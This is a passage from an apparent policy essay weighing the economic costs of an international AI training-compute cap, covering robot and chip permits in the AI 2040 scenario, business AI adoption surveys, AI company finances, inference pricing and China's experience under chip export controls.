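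But a blanket exemption for robots would leave a loophole. A fleet of 100,000 humanoids with these computers would have the theoretical speed of about 26,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in half a day. In practice, their wireless links would make such a training run extremely slow, but connecting the robots by cable while they charged would remove much of that obstacle. Negotiators could exempt chips installed in working machines on condition that the links between the machines stay slow.

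*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending *AI 2040*, makes a similar argument about phones and laptops. It cites the scenario's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware so far was only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

That is reassuring if the aim is to stop frontier models, but less so under the MIRI draft. If a frontier training run is the size of Grok 4's, 0.1% of it is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the draft's limit for a new model and five times its limit for post-training. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, officials therefore have more reason to worry about scattered hardware and are more tempted to regulate ordinary computers.

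### Permits for robots and chips in *AI 2040*

The MIRI draft does not limit how many robots anyone may build, but *AI 2040* eventually does. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review that quotes the scenario at length, the participating countries would limit the growth of robot and chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States would be limited to 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. Companies would need a permit for each robot, and demand would push the price of a permit to around $200,000.

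Governments would auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains. Hamamoto puts the first payment at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. The figures are at least consistent with each other. If companies bought all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of the country's 270 million adults. That total is more than half of what the American economy now produces in a year, so the plan depends on its forecast of extraordinary growth.

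Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production is quadrupling each year, or doubling every six months. The growth started from a tiny base and may well slow. If that pace continued, the world would make about 260 million humanoids in 2032.

The effect of the limit depends on what counts as a robot. Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. If cheap household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners counted towards the limit, they would use up much of the 80 million, and nobody would pay $200,000 for permission to own one. A workable treaty would have to define robots by what they can do, perhaps by whether they can replace a worker or help to build a factory.

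For a household humanoid, the permit could matter more than any training cap. It would cost more than a $130,000 robot like Figure's. If one payment covers five years, a factory that ran its robot 20 hours a day would pay about $5.50 per hour of work, while a family that used one two hours a day would pay about $55. The permits would push robots into factories and warehouses, and most families would have to rent or share one.

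The limits are meant partly to prevent uneven growth, which could start a new arms race. In Astral Codex Ten's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage after ten years. Rapid growth could also produce dangerous technologies faster than governments could monitor them. The scenario would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors from all sides could watch it. A limit on robots would also make it harder for a country to rebuild its chip factories quickly if the agreement collapsed.

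*Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot limit to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to one based on the number each country already had. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and agreeing on a limit for them a year or two later. It adds that if the limit is meant to reduce the harm to workers, 2032 may be too late, because it expects a large shock to employment around 2031.

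Postponing the robot limit seems sensible. The danger it addresses does not exist while manufacturers make a few tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and the dispute over it could delay chip rules that governments consider more urgent. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project team's own estimates give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

### Surveillance and lost innovation

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules in *AI 2040*, which critics have called an Orwellian dystopia, with the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but a month's supply still costs only $14, and the rules have not led to general surveillance. The post's rough guess is that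 the plan would make the chip industry more tightly regulated than about 95% of American industries, up from roughly the middle.

The comparison works well for chips, which come from a few large factories. The post also mentions a little-noticed change in January 2026, when the American government began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China.

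Restricting research differs from restricting chips or robot production because research doesn't need a factory. *AI 2040* describes an alternative, Plan S, that would halt frontier development indefinitely and make AI research taboo, which is close to what MIRI wants. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a taboo would be enough. It predicts that slowing AI progress tenfold would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", with constant disputes about where legitimate research ends.

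Scher and colleagues reply that the group to watch is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believe that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. They also argue that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a serious argument about the worst case, but it does not settle how much surveillance the research rules would need. The team itself estimates that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could make a discovery that needs little hardware.

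American export rules on encryption, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling research, are also a good example for the objection about lost innovation. Until 1996, arms-export rules covered strong encryption, so Netscape gave foreign users of its web browser a weaker version. In 1995, a French student took eight days to break a message protected by that version. The government wanted to keep strong codes from hostile states, but the rules also made online shopping less safe. A ban on more efficient AI could have similar side effects if officials applied it to methods that a robot or a phone app needs.

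Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope their restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI. The AI Futures Project would allow more research to continue but require companies to publish almost all of it. A robotics company could then keep improving its training methods, but it might have to share them with competitors, which would give it less reason to pay for the research. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people will benefit from growth only if they avoid the risks.

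*AI 2040* would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, because nobody can add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. App developers could keep the open models they had, but the newest models would be available only through the companies that run them. Publishing the algorithms is supposed to make up for this by letting perhaps ten companies in several countries build comparable models. That would give large developers a choice of suppliers, but it would do little for a small robotics company that needs a model that runs on the robot itself and keeps working when the connection fails.

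## Business adoption and investment when the best models stop improving

Under a strict training cap, businesses would keep today's models but could no longer expect much better ones every few months. One prediction is that they would keep adopting AI for years, because most use only a fraction of what existing models can do and stable tools would make planning easier. The opposing prediction is that investment would fall and adoption would slow, because companies spend on AI in the expectation that models will improve. The first prediction fits the evidence on ordinary businesses fairly well, while the second fits AI companies and their suppliers better and also applies to work that existing models can't yet do reliably.

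### How many businesses use AI, and how much

Every two weeks the American government asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did so between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that follows the same survey, shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each year, half of American businesses would be using AI at all in about three more years.

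Other measures give very different answers because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the census with a McKinsey poll of people at mostly larger organisations and with payment records from the finance company Ramp. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the Ramp records to report that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but those records cover only the businesses in Ramp's sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives firms with more employees more weight in the American census answers.

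Britain's two official sources on business use of AI are a regular survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI in the department's survey had doubled in a year.

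| Source | Who and what it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from census data | American businesses that used AI in the past two weeks, October 2026 | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same survey weighted by employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ingham, from the telephone survey | British businesses, early 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | British businesses with 10 or more employees, June 2026 | 35% |
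| Benaich, from Ramp | Businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, according to executives | 69% |
| Benaich, from McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% |

For the first prediction, how much a business uses AI matters more than whether it uses any. The surveys all found that use was limited. The ONS found that only 10% of the British firms using AI called their use extensive. Since late 2023, the share of firms using AI had nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. In the American data, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer parts of the business. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

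Firms that haven't adopted AI seldom cite the quality of the models as the reason. In earlier ONS research, the most common obstacles were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise, and firms with stronger management were more likely to adopt it. A business could overcome these obstacles with today's models, unless it can't find a use because current AI does none of its work well. That may be true of some building firms. In construction, 13% of firms use AI, compared with 58% in information and communication.

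Adoption would probably keep growing in the first months after a cap. In early 2025, about 9% of American firms expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual share was close to that. In the first months of 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, and the share using it in October was slightly higher. Such short-term plans probably depend mostly on tools that firms can already buy.

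Anyone using the American survey to measure a treaty's effect would need to account for changes in its wording. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in any business function, which sharply raised reported use. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. Willison also recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large firms losing interest. Under the broader question, use by firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

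### Gaining from tools that stay the same

Existing models can raise productivity in at least some jobs without getting any better. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model. With its help, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled staff gained the most. Businesses that don't yet use such a tool could adopt one under any of the proposed caps.

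Gains across the whole economy have been much smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI saved them about 3% of their time on average, with no measurable change in pay or hours. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

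Supporters of the first prediction would say that firms haven't had time to reorganise. Factory electrification is the classic example. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, showed that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share reached half only around 1920. At first, owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

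This shows how long adoption can take, but electricity also became cheaper and more reliable during those decades, so it doesn't show how adoption goes when a technology's headline performance stops improving. Air travel is a better guide. Jet airliners in the 1960s cruised about as fast as today's, and in 1973 the American government banned civil supersonic flight over land. The number of airline passengers worldwide still rose from about 400 million that year to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Airlines kept cutting fuel use, fares and accidents, and those improvements mattered more to most travellers than speed.

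A training cap would resemble the supersonic ban if developers could still make existing models cheaper and more reliable. The MIRI draft resembles the ban less, because its rules on chips and research would also restrict some of that work.

A cap could speed up adoption in one respect. A firm that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait, especially if it would have to rebuild its software and retrain its staff. If a cap removed that prospect, the firm would gain little by waiting. I expect this effect to matter most for large, expensive projects, though none of the surveys measures it.

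### What a cap in October 2025 would have forgone

The Remote Labor Index is the clearest test of the second prediction, because it measures how much a year of better models improved AI performance on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, half of which had taken professionals more than 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

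Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the model, which a cap would have allowed. But Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and differences that large between current models suggest that the model itself matters a lot.

The change matters commercially because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a business gives every project to an agent, checks the result and pays a professional to redo the failures. If p is the agent's success rate, c is the cost of checking as a share of the professional's fee, and the agent itself costs almost nothing, then:

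- saving = p − c

If checking costs 10% of the fee, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time makes the work 7.5% more expensive, while one that succeeds 41.3% of the time saves about 31%. A cap in October 2025 would have frozen models at the 2.5% level, and using agents for this kind of work would have kept losing money however many years businesses had to reorganise. A cap now would freeze them at a useful but unreliable level, with more than half of the projects still needing a person.

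A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have blocked the improvement. It's impossible to say whether a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have, because Anthropic has not published how much computation it used to train Fable 5.2.

Over roughly the same year, the best score on the index rose about sixteenfold, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about two-fifths. Most businesses would therefore have noticed little difference in the first year of an October 2025 cap. The minority that were ready to hand whole projects to AI would have lost out first, and the rest would have lost out later, once they had caught up with what the capped models could do.

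### Anthropic's accounts and the bet on growth

AI companies have made financial commitments that only make sense if their revenue keeps growing quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) describes the company's securities filing:

- Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.
- Growth over the previous quarter was about 47%, down from about 144%.
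- The operating loss was $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.
- Future spending commitments came to about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion in revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would need about two. Anthropic could still win customers under a training cap, but the cap would remove one of the main reasons to expect growth anywhere near that fast.

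Profits, by contrast, would probably improve at first. The operating loss was only about 3% of operating costs, so even a small cut in research spending would have turned it into a profit. A company that stopped training frontier models could save far more than that, and the glut of chips would probably make short-term contracts cheaper. The company could be comfortably profitable and still be unable to pay for data centres it had ordered when it expected much higher sales.

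Lenders, builders and chip makers would share the loss if AI companies cancelled or renegotiated those orders. How much the AI companies could cancel depends on their contracts, particularly on whether a new treaty would release the parties from them. Negotiators could soften the shock by announcing a cap well in advance, but that would also give companies time for a last round of enormous training runs.

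Investors have reacted calmly to a mild slowdown. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning in late November when it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a cap lasting decades would reduce expected growth far more than a delay of weeks, which leaves it almost intact.

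### Moving research chips to customers

AI companies use much of their computing power for research and training, so a cap would free chips that could serve customers. Suppose a company has total computing power C and uses a share s of it for customers. If it moved everything to them:

- capacity for customers before: s × C
- capacity for customers after: C
- increase: C ÷ (s × C) = 1/s

Companies rarely disclose s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users. That gives s = 29% and an increase of up to 3.5 times. The share has probably changed since then. The table also shows the milder AI Futures Project rule, which would require 70% of computing to go to customers.

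| Share serving customers now | Increase if all chips serve customers | Increase if 70% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 3.5 times |
| 29% | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | None |

These are upper limits. A share of spending only approximates a share of chips, and some research chips may be too old or have too little memory to run the best models economically. Owners of the largest training clusters have also paid for very fast networks between tens of thousands of chips, which aren't needed to serve customers and which inspectors under the MIRI draft might deliberately slow. The buildings, power supply and chips would still be useful. Even a remote site could run an agent that works on a task for an hour, because the user wouldn't notice the distance.

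The increase would also happen only once. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a 3.5-fold increase equals about 16 months of growth. If the MIRI draft's limits on chip production then held growth to 10% a year, customers would have more computing power than without the treaty for about a year and a half, and less after that. A treaty that capped training but left chip production alone would not have this drawback.

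Some companies might shift some resources from research to deployment even without a treaty. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to inference, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has similarly argued for spending more on products. Leicht adds that Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs, so its example may not appeal to the leading laboratories.

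### Why inference has become cheaper

A frozen model can still become much cheaper to use, and for many businesses a lower price is as good as a better model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Better chips explain little of this. According to the same report, hardware costs fell about 30% a year, enough to roughly halve the price over 23 months, which leaves a factor of about 140 to explain. Most of that probably comes from smaller models. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters like GPT-3 (OpenAI has not disclosed its size), the 8-billion-parameter Google model that matched it needed about 22 times less computation per token. The remaining factor of about six would come from better serving software,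 less precise arithmetic and lower profit margins.

The largest of these sources would partly remain even under the MIRI draft. Models the size of Llama 3.1 8B fit under the cap, so they could keep improving for a while, and the price of everyday tasks would keep falling. But a small model that matches today's best may need far more training than the cap allows, and the limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict shrinking the best existing models. The price of the most advanced tasks would therefore fall more slowly than the price of everyday ones.

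Engineers could probably keep improving the software that serves models, and competition would also push prices down, at least while owners of chips once used for research were looking for customers. But the draft's restriction on chip design would end improvements in hardware.

That restriction would rule out chips designed to run a single model. Such chips can be extremely efficient, but they are a poor investment if a better model will replace the one they run within months. If models stopped changing, the chips could pay for themselves over many years. The Canadian start-up Taalas has already built one with Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired into it. Because these chips can't be used to train a large model, negotiators who wanted to make a cap less costly should consider exempting them.

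### Who would gain and who would lose

The cap would affect companies very differently depending on what they sell. These judgements follow from the rules and figures above, not from experience of a cap.

| Business | Cap of 10^24 FLOP with the MIRI draft's other rules | Cap of 10^27 FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|
| App makers | Stable models and cheaper inference at first, but no rescue for products that need better models | Little change for most |
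| Open-weight developers | Existing models become more valuable, but comparable successors are illegal | They can catch up with the leaders |
| Robot makers | Current products continue, while large updates need exemptions | Little direct effect |
| Chip suppliers | Very large loss of sales | Smaller loss, depending on demand for inference |
| Leading AI companies | Higher profits at first, little growth, and protection from new rivals | Rivals gradually erode their lead |

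App makers could plan more easily. Now, a start-up can spend a year building a feature and then find that the next model does it unaided. Under a cap that would happen less often, and firms that know a particular trade well could build on a model they understood. Start-ups that promised investors abilities they expected the next model to have would be in trouble.

Chip suppliers have the most to lose. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia earned about $51 billion of its $57 billion revenue from data centres. If limits like those in the MIRI draft had cut AI chip production by four-fifths and prices had stayed the same, the company would have lost more than 70% of that quarter's revenue. Scarcity could raise the price of each chip, but the supply of chips no longer used for training would tend to lower it.

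A low cap would give lasting protection to the leading AI companies that had already exceeded it, because nobody else could legally train a rival to their best models. Their ability to raise prices would still be limited, because businesses can download models that are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would protect the leaders less, because competitors could keep training until they reached the same limit.

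Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies calling for slower development may be sincere, but argues that a slowdown would also help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. One such overhang is the gap between what the models can do and what customers pay for, and the low rates of extensive use in the surveys reflect it. A government writing a cap should therefore treat the leading companies' support for it with some caution, and consider how to stop them from overcharging customers who have no alternative.

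The effect on robot makers is the hardest to predict. Only 2% of British firms with 10 or more employees use AI in robotics, according to the ONS, and most commercial robots work in controlled places where current models are good enough. Investors who could no longer fund larger chatbots might put more money into robots. But if they lost heavily on data centres, they might stop investing in AI altogether, which would hurt start-ups with few sales first.

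### China under American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest real-world test of limiting a large economy's computing power, and both AI use and robot deployment have continued there. According to China's official internet statistics, 515 million people used generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined.

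These figures support the view that a country can adopt AI and robots widely without the best chips. They are less useful for predicting a treaty's effects than they seem, because Chinese developers could still train large models using stockpiled chips, weaker chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell them, and computing power rented abroad. These developers could also learn from foreign research and from the outputs of stronger American models. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no stronger models elsewhere to learn from.

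In another way, the chip controls are harsher than a training cap. They leave Chinese companies short of chips to run models for customers, whereas a cap would free up chips for this. China's experience may therefore overstate the harm a cap would do to everyday AI use and understate the harm to progress. The robot figures are the weakest part of the comparison, because most factory robots follow programmed movements and companies would have installed them whatever happened to AI.

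The comparison also bears on whether China would sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to slow China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. A low training cap could look like such a deal, since American companies would keep the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues, however, list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both can be right, because the cap would preserve today's small gap in models while removing America's chance to widen it with more chips.

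### Whether slowing down would help adoption

Some supporters of pacing present it as good for the industry. Rao (2026) sums this up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht argues that if AI advances faster than institutions can handle, a frightened government may take control of the industry or restrict who can use AI. On this view, slower progress at the frontier would make a crackdown less likely by letting cyber-defenders catch up and businesses go on adopting existing tools.

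Leicht does not favour a long halt, and thinks that pausing and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He describes three kinds of pacing, which he would combine in sequence:

- Input limits reduce the computing power or other resources that go into improving AI.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period.

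A training-compute cap is closest to an input limit, which Leicht considers easy to measure but fairly easy to game. He warns that politicians without a better plan will resort to blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

Economic theory offers some support for speed limits over a fixed cap. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator facing a technology whose effects people learn partly by expanding its use or development and partly by waiting. They prove that a limit on how fast the technology may grow, adjusted as people learn, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon. Under a fixed cap at 10^24 FLOP, people could still learn from wider use of existing models, but not from larger ones.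 The result depends on the paper's assumptions, and Scher and colleagues would object that nobody would survive a mistake with superintelligence to learn from it.

The cost of a cap depends mostly on what future models would have been worth, and economists disagree widely about that. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) put the total productivity gain over a decade at no more than 0.66%. Both estimates mainly cover the gains from businesses adopting the kind of AI that people foresaw in 2023 and 2024. Much of that value would survive a cap, so critics of a pause would overstate its cost if they cited the full 7%.

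The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. The same gain across the American economy would be worth about $250 billion a year. Even if a cap eliminated all of it, the loss would be closer to a mild slowdown than a depression, although cancelled data centres would add financial damage. People who expect AI to do most work within a decade would estimate a loss many times larger.

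Besides its costs to industry and markets, Scher and colleagues' agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", as they admit. They regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. They also expect a halt to give governments time to deal with mass unemployment, which is a benefit only if rapid automation would otherwise have arrived. People who expect AI to transform the economy faster should expect a cap to cost more in lost growth, but they also have a stronger case for one.
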